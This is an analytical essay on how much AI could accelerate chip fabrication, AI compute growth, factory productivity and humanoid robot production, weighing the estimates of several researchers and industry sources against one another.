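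Lithography determines how quickly logic and memory production can expand over the next two years. *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026) reports that ASML said in October that its planned supply for those years would not fully meet demand, and that it was looking for ways to add more than the 30% it had discussed for 2028. Some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030. In *ASML weighs more capacity after a record €11.7 billion quarter*, Nordqvist (2026) points out that interest in a future order is not a sale and that customers can still change their forecasts before delivery.

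### A Samsung engineer's estimate

*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer who develops AI for a Samsung fab in the United States, estimates how much faster chipmaking capacity would grow if AI could do all digital office work at ten times human speed. The engineer starts from SEMI's projection that capacity for advanced chips (7 nanometres and below) will grow 14% a year. With the AI, the engineer expects 16.8 to 18.2% a year over the next two to three years. For chips of all kinds, growth would rise from 7% to between 8.4 and 9.1% a year.

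Capacity that grows 14% a year doubles in about 5.3 years, and the AI would shorten that to between 4.1 and 4.5 years. After three years, the world would have 59 to 65% more advanced capacity than at the start, instead of 48% more. Chip production alone would then contribute very little to a rapid takeoff.

The engineer raises the projected growth rates by 20 to 30% without deriving that increase from a model of the supply chain, and calls the figure "ultimately a guess" based on personal experience and reading. The engineer also expects to be wrong about specific timelines, because companies keep the relevant data to themselves. The engineer is 70 to 80% confident in the analysis of the bottlenecks, but much less confident about what such AI could do. The post is still worth examining closely because few people who write about AI takeoff have worked in a fab.

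The engineer thinks the AI could plan construction, design factories, train technicians and trace the causes of defects, and that some engineering work might go 100 to 1,000 times as fast. The estimate is low because of the delays that would remain even if all the office work took no time.

#### Lithography machines

One of those delays comes from the supply of EUV machines. The Samsung engineer gives ASML's output as about 65 a quarter in some places and about 65 a year in others. The yearly figure is correct, according to ASML's own reports, which put its capacity for the whole of 2026 at about 65. The company sold 67 new lithography machines in the first quarter of 2026, 86 in the second and 113 in the third, but those totals include older and simpler types. The quarterly figure in the post may come from one of these broader totals.

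Assembling an EUV machine takes four to five months, or seven to nine including installation at the customer's fab. ASML also relies on specialised suppliers to grind optics and make other precision parts. These suppliers would need time to expand even if AI did all of ASML's planning. The engineer would reconsider if AI helped ASML go from making 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, which would require growth of about 75% a year.

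That is a demanding test, and much slower growth would still undermine the estimate. ASML plans to raise output by 30% in 2027 without any such AI. If deliveries kept growing at that rate, the number of machines in use would eventually grow about as fast, well above the engineer's 18.2%. Wafer capacity might grow more slowly than the number of machines, because newer chips tend to need more EUV printing per wafer. One or two years of expansion is also too little to establish a trend. But ASML raised its plans several times in 2026 because customers wanted more machines, so some of the slow growth in earlier years came from weaker demand, not from the physical difficulty of building the machines.

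#### Learning from real wafers

A new manufacturing process also takes time to master. To raise yield, the share of chips that work, engineers run wafers through thousands of steps, study the failures, change the settings and try again. A single run can take months, and leading-edge fabs have historically needed one to two years to get yields up. A change at step 50 can cause a defect at step 350, and some faults appear only when a fab is processing a thousand wafers a day. Sensors also miss some problems. The Samsung engineer therefore doubts that AI could replace physical runs with simulation, however good its analysis.

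The engineer works on improving yields, so this part of the argument deserves particular weight. But people can learn more from each round even though the length of a run limits how many rounds fit into a year. If a run takes three months, a two-year effort can fit eight successive rounds. AI that chose better experiments and tested more settings side by side might need only four or five. The delay also matters more for developing new generations of chips than for making more of the existing ones, because a company that builds a second fab for a process it has already mastered can reuse most of what it knows.

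#### Fixed chemical and construction times

Other delays are chemical or mechanical. Concrete takes about a month to reach full strength. New equipment has to run for weeks or months before slow-developing faults show up, and crews cannot install machines until the building is finished. The Samsung engineer says construction takes 18 to 38 months and expects AI to save three to six months through better scheduling.

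Taiwan is at the fast end of that range and the United States at the slow end. Concrete takes as long to cure in both places, so most of the 20-month difference probably comes from regulation, local experience and the way builders organise the work. These can be hard to change, but they are not physical limits. An AI that only helped American builders match Taiwanese ones would save several times as much time as the engineer allows.

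#### Robots and the time horizon

The Samsung engineer thinks humanoid robots would add little. Advanced fabs already run automatically except for maintenance and repair, and a robot that fitted the wrong seal to a $300 million machine could cause enormous losses. Technicians are scarce, and one industry projection is that 39% of American technician jobs could be vacant by 2030, but a fab can train people for entry-level roles in eight to ten weeks. These are reasonable arguments against robots inside fabs, but they are weaker against robots that build the fabs or make parts for ASML, where much of the delay arises.

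The estimate is also low partly because the engineer asks what AI would do to chip production over the next decade but gives numbers for only two to three years. Fabs will make most of those years' chips with machines they have already ordered, so AI could not change much in that time even if it later made expansion much faster. And the 14% baseline is for advanced logic, whereas the component in shortest supply in 2026 is memory. The estimate is plausible for the first few years after such AI appears but is a poor guide to the rest of the decade.

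### Why AI compute grows faster than wafer capacity

AI compute can grow quickly even if wafer capacity grows slowly. The compute that the industry adds in a year depends on how many advanced wafers the fabs make, what share of them goes to AI, and how much computing power each wafer yields. If wafer capacity grows 14% a year while AI compute grows 2.3-fold, then better chips and a rising AI share must together contribute roughly a doubling each year. Designers may be able to keep improving chips for a long time, but the AI share can only rise until it reaches 100%.

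The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that the slow construction of fabs has not yet held AI back as much as it will. He is answering the common objection that hardware production has always expanded more slowly than algorithms have improved, so past AI progress already reflects the delay and there is no reason to expect a change. Individual AI companies could raise their hardware spending three- to fourfold a year while total chip production rose much more slowly, because AI was taking a growing share of production. When Greenblatt made the argument, AI accounted for roughly 20% of TSMC's volume, and continuing the trend would have required more than TSMC's entire output by 2027. He expects that by around 2030 either the growth in spending will have to slow or TSMC will have to expand much faster than usual.

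Later data show that the reallocation is well advanced on the newest production lines. SemiAnalysis estimates that AI uses just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nanometre output in 2026 and projects 86% for 2027, according to The Decoder. Once AI has 86%, taking all the remaining wafers would increase its supply by at most 16%. Demand for phones has fallen, partly because the memory shortage has raised their prices, and this has made the shift easier.

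Across all advanced lines, AI has more capacity left to take over. Epoch AI estimates that the four big American designers used only about 12% of the world's 3 to 5 nanometre wafers in 2025, compared with over 90% of the high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The SemiAnalysis percentage is not comparable, because it covers a single process and counts all AI-related wafers. Going from 12% to 100% would multiply the supply of logic wafers for AI by about eight. If AI's share doubled every year, that would take three years. If the computing power of each wafer also rose by 35% a year, an assumed but fairly typical figure, AI's share could rise more slowly and still deliver the same growth in computing power, so the reallocation would last a little over five years. Counting from 2025, it would end between 2028 and 2030, close to Greenblatt's date. It would probably end earlier in practice,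 since phone and computer makers will pay a lot for the last few wafers.

After that, growth in AI compute would depend on better chips and more wafers. With the same 35% improvement and 14% more wafers each year, compute would double about every 19 months, compared with every 10 months at the recent pace. Raising wafer growth to 18.2%, the top of the Samsung engineer's range, would shorten this only to about 18 months. If wafer capacity could grow 30% a year, as fast as ASML plans to expand its output, the doubling time would be about 15 months. AI progress would continue at any of these rates, but compute would grow clearly more slowly than it did when today's forecasters formed their expectations.

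AI could speed up chip design most directly, because much of the work happens on computers. The Samsung engineer deliberately leaves out improvements in chip design and software, and accepts that a takeoff of less than a year could still happen without more hardware.

### Lead times for larger investments

Epoch AI also expects compute to grow more slowly, but bases this on how investors behave. It defines lead time as the time between planning a new AI model and deploying it. When AI companies needed only a few million dollars of computing, they could rent it almost immediately. As they grew, they had to buy chips, then build data centres, and at some point they will have to pay for new fabs.

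| Company's investment in compute | Main constraint | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Close to zero |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a fab substantially | 2 years |
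| $300 billion | Building a new leading-edge fab | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI concludes from these estimates that each tenfold increase in compute lengthens lead times by about a year. It also argues that investors will not pay for a thousandfold increase all at once, because the returns are too uncertain. They will instead fund a smaller expansion, see what the resulting AI earns, and then decide whether to go further. Longer lead times make each stage longer, so compute grows more slowly. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and was increasing it about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030. Adjusting for longer lead times, Epoch AI projects that it will reach that level around 2035.

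Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes fewer than two tenfold increases, so the rule would lengthen a single lead time by less than two years. The projection reaches 2035, a five-year delay, because the delays accumulate from one investment to the next. Epoch AI acknowledges that its argument assumes investors cannot judge the returns until a model is in use. If they order the next round of fabs and data centres before the last one has paid off, the stages overlap and most of the accumulated delay disappears.

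By late 2026 investors were overlapping the stages to some extent, committing money before they knew what the last data centres had earned. Customers were asking ASML about machines for 2029 and 2030, and offering to finance memory factories. In *Dylan Patel* (Patel 2026), an interview with the founder of SemiAnalysis, he puts capital spending on AI infrastructure at a little over $1 trillion in 2026 and more than $2 trillion in 2028. About a third of the new compute is for OpenAI and Anthropic, and some of their contracts are based on the assumption that they will spend trillions of dollars a year towards the end of the decade.

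But the same forecast implies slower growth of about 41% a year, from $1 trillion to $2 trillion in two years. OpenAI and Anthropic could still grow faster than that by taking a larger share of the total, but this is another kind of reallocation that has to end.

Epoch AI accepts that companies can shorten some lead times, as xAI did with Colossus, and that each tenfold step might add as little as four months. It thinks AI and robots could shorten lead times further, but calls this very speculative. It also notes that the rule applies to a company's whole stock of compute, so a company can keep enlarging its biggest training runs for another year or two by devoting more of its chips to them, though that leaves fewer for experiments and customers.

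### Ways to get more chips sooner

One reply to these forecasts is that companies could spend far more. TSMC's expansion supports this view, since the company is on course to multiply its packaging capacity by nine in three years after a shortage made expansion profitable. Fabs also cost little compared with the revenue from their chips. Patel and his interviewer discuss how $6 billion of fab spending can enable more than $1 trillion of final revenue. With returns like that, AI companies could afford to pay equipment makers a large premium for speed.

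Higher spending does less to raise production at short notice. ASML's customers are willing to buy more machines than it can make in 2027, and no price would get the extra machines built that year. ASML also has reason to be cautious because, as Nordqvist explains, it has to commit resources long before delivery and bears the risk that customers' plans or trade rules will change in the meantime. Firm orders and finance from customers reduce that risk, so higher spending should have more effect in 2029 than in 2027. Some easy expansion may also remain. In July ASML's managers were still planning to grow within the company's existing buildings, without new clean rooms, according to Webull's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

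AI companies can also use older production lines, and already do. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips use a TSMC process from the 5 nanometre family, as do chips from Google and Amazon. As phone makers move to newer processes, they free up capacity on older ones. TSMC has also moved some steps of 3 nanometre production to other fabs to free up space. Chips from older lines do less computation per wafer and use more electricity for the same work. They also need memory, so this option would help more with a logic shortage than with the shortage of late 2026.

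Existing factories could also produce more. ASML sells upgrades that let installed machines process more wafers, and its income from service and upgrades reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But a faster lithography machine helps only if the rest of the fab can keep up. Fabs can also improve yields without new machines, and AI is well suited to the defect analysis this requires. Eliminating every defect in a fab where 70% of chips work would produce at most 43% more working chips, a one-time gain slightly less than three years of ordinary expansion at 14% a year.

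## What software can change in existing factories

Advanced chip factories already run almost automatically, so AI has fairly little to improve on the factory floor. Most other factories depend on people to load machines, fit parts together and deal with breakdowns, so better software could raise their output before anyone builds a new plant. Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, call this AI-directed human labour and treat it as the first stage of an industrial explosion, in which physical production eventually accelerates because machines can build more machines without human labour.

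In their account, a manual worker carries a phone or similar device with a camera and microphone, and an AI system follows the work and gives advice along the way. The system also uses recordings of many workers to find better procedures for the whole plant, and on large projects it reassigns tasks as conditions change. None of this requires better robots, so it could start as soon as AI is good enough at planning and instruction. In the podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill also place AI-directed labour earlier than self-reproducing machines.

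### Software and the equipment it needs

A factory can make some of these improvements with the equipment it has. Others need new hardware or a different layout.

| Change | What software can do | What else the factory may need |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduling | Reorder jobs using existing records | Sensors on machines that do not report their status |
| Fault prediction | Look for warning signs in machine data | More sensors, spare parts, technicians |
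| Directing workers | Give instructions by phone | Cameras or headsets at each workstation |
| Longer hours | Plan shifts and supervise at night | More staff and materials, time for maintenance |
| Flexible robot arms | Replace fixed programs with control that responds to what a camera shows | Cameras, grippers, lighting, safety equipment, sometimes a new line |

Scheduling comes closest to a pure software change. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that 91% of the American factories it studied stored at least some information digitally in 2021.

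Fault prediction is difficult. *FactoryBench* (2026) tested whether six leading language models could read and reason about data from industrial robots. The models scored well below 50% on the structured questions after a correction for guessing, and an agent with forecasting and statistics tools did no better overall. Newer systems have since overtaken GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, so scores may have risen. Even a correct warning saves no time until a technician replaces the part.

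Longer hours could matter more than any of these. A plant that runs 40 hours a week uses its machines for less than a quarter of the 168 hours available. But steel mills and chemical plants generally run around the clock already, and they supply the materials that other factories would need to run longer.

### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output. They multiply gains of about 2-fold from more productive workers, 3-fold from better-run firms and 2-fold from office workers who take manual jobs after AI replaces them. The product is 12, which they round to 10. They present the analysis as a rough research note.

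The figure for workers is based on differences in pay and output. American labourers earn $13 to $26 an hour, but that range compares the lowest paid with the highest, whereas the estimate concerns the gap between the average worker and the best. Pay also varies with local living costs, unions and seniority, which better instructions would not change. Studies of output within firms are more useful, and they imply that a worker three standard deviations above the mean, roughly the best one in 700, produces 1.6 to 1.9 times the average. On those figures, AI would have to raise everyone slightly above that level to double output. It can supply missing knowledge, but not strength, stamina or practised manual skill. On an assembly line, a faster worker also has to wait for the slowest station.

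The calculation assumes that workers' productivity follows a normal distribution. Commenters on the forum version of *The Industrial Explosion* raised David Manheim's objection that the best workers may outperform others by far more than a normal distribution implies. This could be true of quality and reliability, which counts of output don't measure, but Manheim had no data on manual workers.

The threefold gain for firms comes from a similar comparison. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that raising a firm's productivity by two standard deviations would multiply it by 1.7 to 3.7. They use two standard deviations instead of three because productive firms often have better machines. But these firms often have better workers too, and Davidson and Hadshar have already counted that gain separately, so multiplying the two gains probably counts some of the improvement twice.

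Some experimental evidence suggests that management matters this much. McElheran and colleagues cite a field experiment in Indian factories by the economist Nicholas Bloom and coauthors. Its results imply that a plant scoring one standard deviation higher for structured management, which includes setting clear targets and tracing the causes of problems, has about 60% higher total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs). Two standard deviations at the same rate would give a 2.7-fold gain, so a factor of three is conceivable for badly run plants, though well-run plants have much less to gain.

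The extra manual workers would need machines. In a plant with idle hours they could work a second shift, so this gain largely overlaps with the one from longer hours. In a plant without idle hours they would have to share the machines. If labour and machines have equal weight in the production function that economists use for research, twice as many workers, each twice as productive, would only double output at an elasticity of one. At r = −0.4, the estimate from American manufacturing, output would rise about 1.8-fold. Multiplying by three for better-run firms gives a total increase of between 5.5-fold and 6-fold, or about 3-fold using the 60% gain from India instead.

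Materials also limit output. A factory that makes ten times as many washing machines needs about ten times as much steel, unless designers make the machines lighter. Cutting waste helps only a little, because a plant that scraps 10% of its steel could make just 11% more products if it scrapped none. Mines and mills would therefore have to expand too. One commenter on the forum version gave average lead times for a mine of 1.8 years for planning and permits and 2.6 years for construction and start-up, after more than a decade of exploration and study. Faster permits and round-the-clock crews could shorten this, but opening a mine still means building new capacity rather than getting more from existing factories.

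Davidson and Hadshar recognise part of this problem. In a footnote, they consider whether better workers and firms could make robot production double six times as fast, but call that aggressive because new factories are hard to build quickly. For existing factories as a whole, a two- or threefold rise in output is easier to defend than a tenfold one, though even that would be extraordinary within a few years.

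### What AI has done to factory productivity

So far, AI has tended to make factories less productive at first. McElheran and colleagues worked with the US Census Bureau on a mandatory survey of factories in 2021 and linked the answers to the plants' accounts. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI. The main study scores each plant on its use of AI for tasks such as scheduling, quality control and maintenance, and on its use of technologies such as machine vision. Among plants of similar size, industry, management, equipment and other software, those that scored one standard deviation higher were 1.33% less productive.

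Plants choose whether to adopt AI, so a simple comparison could mislead. McElheran and colleagues therefore also used the fact that plants adopted less AI when their managers reported a lack of AI expertise. If that expertise affects productivity only through AI use, this comparison isolates AI's effect. By this method, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use reduced productivity by about 44%. However, no test can fully confirm the assumption, and the estimate applies only to plants whose decision depended on expertise. These were about 3% of the sample, and few were highly digitised. A comparison of changes within firms between 2012 and 2017 found a fall of about 2%. All three methods find a decline, but the smaller figures are much more plausible for a typical plant.

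Firms that used more AI in 2017 had faster growth in employment, sales and output per worker over the next four years. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker. Economists call this pattern of early losses and later gains a productivity J-curve. The later results cover only firms that survived until 2021, and they do not show when the gains outweigh the initial losses.

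Plants at least 25 years old did worst, partly because when they adopted AI they cut back on practices such as reviewing performance figures with front-line staff and making sure that workers knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues calculate that these cutbacks account for about half of the older plants' losses. The practices had helped managers learn from the people who saw problems on the line. An AI system that directs workers could make the losses worse if workers stop reporting what its cameras miss. It could also reverse them by collecting workers' observations more thoroughly than a whiteboard does.

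The survey predates the spread of chatbots and AI agents. *Productivity Dynamics of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Morikawa, 2026) has newer data from 1,609 workers in Japan's machinery industry, surveyed in November 2024 and again a year later. The share using AI at work rose from 14.4% to 34.2%. On average, users applied it to 11.5% of their tasks and thought it made those tasks 18.8% more efficient. Morikawa multiplied the two figures for each user and found an average productivity gain of 3.4%, with a median of only 1%. Across the whole industry, including workers who did not use AI, the average gain was 1.1%, up from 0.7% the year before.

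Morikawa projects that AI will add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a year to the industry's productivity growth. At 0.4% a year, output per worker would take more than 170 years to double. These figures depend on workers' own impressions of AI that mostly helps with research, documents and similar work, so they are a poor guide to what much more capable AI could do. The share of tasks that people use AI for also limits the gain. Even if AI had cut the time for those 11.5% of tasks to zero, a typical user would have produced only about 13% more. But people who used AI in both years increased its share of their tasks from 13.3% to 17.6%.

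### New control for robot arms

More than four million robots already work in factories, and most of them repeat motions that an engineer programmed in advance. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that these machines have been limited by their control rather than their hardware. Industrial arms have exceeded human strength and precision for over half a century, but they could not see or think. Binder points out that people have long used remote-controlled machines for skilled work such as surgery and underwater construction. If AI could replace the human operator, an ordinary arm could handle mixed parts and switch between jobs.

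Engineers at Siemens tried something close to this at a factory in Erlangen, Germany. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt, Meister and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which used two standard commercial robot arms and π0.5, a general-purpose model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. The arms had to take a transparent bag of accessories from a pile, push it into the gap beside a product in a carton, and press it flat enough for the lid to close. After practice in a laboratory, the team spent about two weeks at the factory. They recorded 2,535 examples (about ten hours) by steering the arms themselves, and retrained the model after each round of recording.

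The team needed new hardware as well as new software. They made special fingertips, added lights and cameras, and built fixtures to hold the bin and carton in place. They also had to change the method, because the model could not reliably shake the contents to the bottom of the bag or curl the bag as a person would. Even so, they write that the success rates "did not meet expectations". In 65% of the failures, some of the contents stayed on top of the product, and in 23% the robot picked up several bags at once. Many failures came from poor camera views. A more capable model might learn to get a better camera angle, but it could not use information that no camera captures.

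Other tests suggest that reliability is improving but is still low for unattended work. Li and Chen (2025), in *Transferring Vision-Language-Action Models to Industry Applications*, found that an earlier model in the same family succeeded about 60% of the time at simple grasping and misplaced objects by up to 2.2 centimetres, too much for most assembly. In a one-hour continuous run, the model introduced in *Habilis-β* (2026) completed 124 tasks with an 82.7% success rate, compared with 19 tasks and 19.6% for π0.5. But the Habilis-β model still needed human intervention about every 137 seconds.

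A robot can be worth using even if it is slower than a person. In *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, a 2026 study of soldering, the robot took longer over each piece but did not need breaks. The researchers projected that its output would overtake a person's about an hour into an eight-hour shift. An operator had to load and remove material every 12 to 15 minutes but could test finished parts in between.

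*Models Matter* (2026) reports on four assembly tasks from German industry that robots learned in 20 minutes to three hours. The robots then took roughly three to four times as long as a person to do each task. A robot that takes four times as long but runs all week produces about as much as one person working 40 hours. Setting up and levelling the tables for the group of research robots took 310 hours, far longer than the learning. AI can improve millions of installed arms quickly only if this kind of site work also becomes much faster.

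### Whether AI spreads like electric motors or like new staff

Narayanan expects such practical obstacles to slow AI's economic effects even when its abilities advance quickly. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, he and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took a long time to change the economy after people understood the science.

Factories were slow to benefit from electricity. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but four decades later electric motors drove only a little over half of the machinery in American factories. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power around the building. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work, often in a new building.

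The Census results fit this history. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play", because it requires changes throughout an organisation. Factories are still cautious about newer systems. *The Great Acceleration* (2026), a survey by the industry association Manufacturers Alliance, found that about 6% of companies had AI agents in live production and another 32% were running pilots. The association thinks people's readiness to trust and master AI limits the pace of adoption more than the technology does. But factories may also hold back because the technology is weak. In the 2021 Census survey, 28% of plant managers said it was hard to identify a use for AI, and more capable systems would have more uses.

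Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like skilled labourers than like cars or trains. A company has to work out how to use a new kind of machine, but it can assign a competent new employee a job and expect them to learn the rest. AI with the same abilities could read the manuals, question colleagues and help redesign the production line. Binder also argues that a few years of slow adoption matter little when nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable if the question is whether an industrial explosion will happen, but a few years could be most of the difference between a fast takeoff and a slow one.

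The comparison with new staff works better for planning and engineering than for manual work. A new employee already has eyes and hands, whereas the Siemens team had to supply cameras, fingertips and fixtures. Narayanan also accepts that his framework might fail after a break with the past, such as AI that improves itself. Part of his disagreement with Binder is therefore about whether AI as capable as a skilled employee would be such a break.

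If AI spreads like new staff, the tenth factory should need far less engineering than the first, and a better model should raise output on an unaltered production line. If it spreads like electric motors, each site will need its own redesign, and new plants will continue to benefit more than old ones. A company with many factories could test which is true by introducing the same system at randomly chosen dates and recording output, defects and hours of installation work. Another Census survey could show whether the initial fall in productivity is smaller or shorter with newer AI, especially in the older plants that lost most.

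## How fast robots could be manufactured

Better software can get more out of a factory's existing machines and workers, but a factory without robots has to wait for someone to build them. If robots became able to do most manual work tomorrow, employers would want far more of them than anyone could supply, because billions of people do such work. Production would then limit how quickly robots could be adopted. Denain and Rivière (2026) examine this case for Epoch AI in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* They assume that buyers and money are plentiful and look for what would run short.

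### Output in 2025

Denain and Rivière begin with how many robots manufacturers made in 2025 and how quickly output had been growing since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (four-legged robots) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
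| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

Humanoid robots get the most attention because they could work in places designed for people. If output kept doubling every six months, manufacturers would make about 75 million of them in 2031. Denain and Rivière distrust this projection because going from a few hundred robots to a few thousand takes much less new capacity than going from 500,000 to a million. Also, most buyers in 2025 wanted humanoids for research or publicity, so their purchases are a poor guide to what employers would order. The trend is still some evidence that production could grow quickly, because many products grew more slowly at a similar stage and humanoid makers had not yet invested much in automated production lines.

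The quadruped trend is more reliable. Companies buy these robots for inspection and security, and Chinese manufacturers now charge over 90% less than the American firm Boston Dynamics, with the cheapest models at about $1,600. The market for robotic arms is mature and grows slowly, though the expansion of Chinese manufacturing set off a second wave of growth in the 2010s. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, which gives a newer and slightly higher count than Epoch AI's, reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, up 11% on the year before. The federation forecasts 655,000 for 2026 and 806,000 for 2029, growth of about 7% a year.

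### What past surges in demand achieved

To estimate how much a sudden rise in demand could speed up manufacturing, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which war forced manufacturers to expand. The table shows how many times larger output became each year before and after demand rose. The last column divides the second figure by the first.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Acceleration |
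|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25-fold | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57-fold | 4.47-fold | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32-fold | 1.91-fold | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65-fold | 4.7 |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | None | 1.7-fold | 1.7 |
| World FPV drones, Ukraine war | 1.11-fold | 1.32-fold | 1.2 |

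Denain and Rivière conclude that a demand shock speeds up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. This range covers the four cases they consider most comparable and excludes the two extremes, synthetic rubber and FPV drones. Synthetic rubber started from almost nothing, and the United States needed four years to build the industry even with huge government investment. Small workshops made the first FPV drones, which a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Drone makers reached more than 2 million a year without purpose-built factories, but growth in world production accelerated by a factor of only 1.2.

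Applying the 1.4 to 2.2 range to the robot trends gives a doubling time of 5 to 8 months for quadrupeds and 10 to 16 months for arms, drones and wheeled robots. Denain and Rivière assume that the doubling time for humanoids lengthens to nine months by the end of 2027, when output reaches about 200,000 a year. If the shock arrives then and growth accelerates for three years, manufacturers would make 10 to 30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

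The result depends heavily on the choice of cases. With the two extremes included, the same method gives anything from about 5 million to over 300 million. The method also multiplies each acceleration by a growth rate that is already very high. To reach 30 million, humanoid output would have to grow more than fivefold every year for three years, faster than anything in the table. At the growth rates these products achieved after their shocks, it would reach between 0.5 million and 20 million.

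American wartime tank production is the best precedent for humanoid robots, because tank output was already growing about as fast as Denain and Rivière expect humanoid output to grow. Growth at the wartime tank rate would produce about 18 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. But the government could order car makers to switch to tanks, whereas robot makers would have to outbid the car industry for its plants and workers. The profits from replacing human labour might let them.

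### Building the factories

Historical growth rates don't show what would slow robot production in particular, so Denain and Rivière also estimate how long it would take to build the factories. Their best comparison is Tesla's car plant in Shanghai, which began trial production eight months after groundbreaking. They think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint, though 10 to 12 is more usual. In most Western countries, a new plant takes two years or more. Western manufacturers could save time by converting car plants, which takes 6 to 10 months. Ford needed 8 to 10 months to convert its Louisville plant to electric vehicles.

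Denain and Rivière base their estimate of how many factories the world would need on RoboFab, a humanoid robot plant owned by the American company Agility Robotics. It covers 70,000 square feet, and Agility aims to make 10,000 robots a year there. They assume it will make 60% of that, or about 0.09 robots per square foot a year. At that rate, making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet, equal to about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. RoboFab currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year, so Agility's target alone would be weak evidence for the 0.09 figure. But car factories produce about 0.1 vehicles per square foot a year, which makes the figure believable for a large plant with a settled design.

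Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build these factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them is probably low. Agility plans to employ 500 people at RoboFab, and at the same number of workers per square foot, 110 million square feet of factories would need nearly 800,000, though larger plants should need fewer workers per robot. Even needing that many workers would probably not stop the expansion, because most of the jobs do not require advanced skills and companies could train people during construction.

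### Gears and other parts

The reducer, a set of gears between a motor and a joint, is the component most likely to run short. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer lowers the speed and increases the force, so a small motor can lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot typically has 20 to 40 reducers.

Denain and Rivière calculate how many robots the supply of each component would allow by dividing the world's yearly output by the number that one robot needs. Manufacturers make about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which suit load-bearing joints such as the thighs. A fairly simple humanoid uses six, so this would be enough for 500,000 robots. The yearly output of 2 million cycloidal reducers, which are common in elbows, would also be enough for 500,000 robots, at four each. Manufacturers make about 12 million strain wave reducers a year, which fit into tight spaces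 such as wrists, and these would be enough for a million humanoids.

The ceiling of 500,000 is about 30 times the number of humanoids made in 2025. Reaching it would require humanoid makers to buy the world's entire supply of reducers, which other machines, including industrial arms, also need. Other parts would run short only at higher volumes. Supplies of torque sensors and of the encoders that measure a joint's position would each allow 1.25 million humanoids a year, and servo motors about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries, bearings and wiring are far from limiting production. Manufacturers make 7 billion cameras a year, and a million humanoids would use less than 0.1% of them.

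Reducer makers can expand much more easily than chipmakers because they work to tolerances of micrometres instead of nanometres and do not need clean rooms. Chinese suppliers are investing heavily, accept lower profits than the established Japanese firms, and work close to the companies that assemble the robots. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand. They think it could rise 10- to 30-fold after a demand shock, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. The upper half of their forecast depends on this second estimate, which is a judgement about an industry that has never had to grow so fast.

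### How many robots by 2030

Denain and Rivière combine these limits in a scenario where the demand shock comes at the end of 2027. Manufacturers spend much of 2028 building capacity, which leaves about two years of production at full speed. They consider a rate of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively and several waves of factories open on time. Anything above 15 million would require unusually good luck and probably robots with simple hands.

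The central estimate for quadrupeds is higher, at 8 to 15 million a year, because they are simpler and manufacturers already make more of them. Drone makers depend less on special factories and could reach 100 to 200 million a year without hitting hard limits.

The "clearly achievable" range for humanoids is cautious. If output kept doubling every nine months after 2027, without a demand shock, it would reach about 3.2 million a year by the end of 2030. Only the higher range depends on a shock. But a shock today would start from a much smaller industry than one at the end of 2027, so the same three years of growth would produce fewer robots.

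Even 10 million humanoids a year is few compared with the world's manual workforce. Making a billion at that rate would take a century, so production would have to keep growing long after 2030 before robots did most physical work. If a software intelligence explosion compressed many years of AI progress into one year, most of that progress would happen before the first new robot factories were running at full speed.

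### Testing the assumptions

Denain and Rivière assume that ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. More capable AI could help them settle designs, qualify suppliers and plan construction. As with chip factories, this would save the most time in Western countries, where construction takes longest. If AI helped new factories open six months earlier, output on any later date would be roughly twice as high at this scenario's growth rates, provided that reducer makers expanded as quickly.

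AI could also raise output at the plants that make reducers. A threefold gain, well below the tenfold estimate in *The Industrial Explosion*, would raise the maximum from 500,000 humanoids a year to 1.5 million without any new reducer plants.

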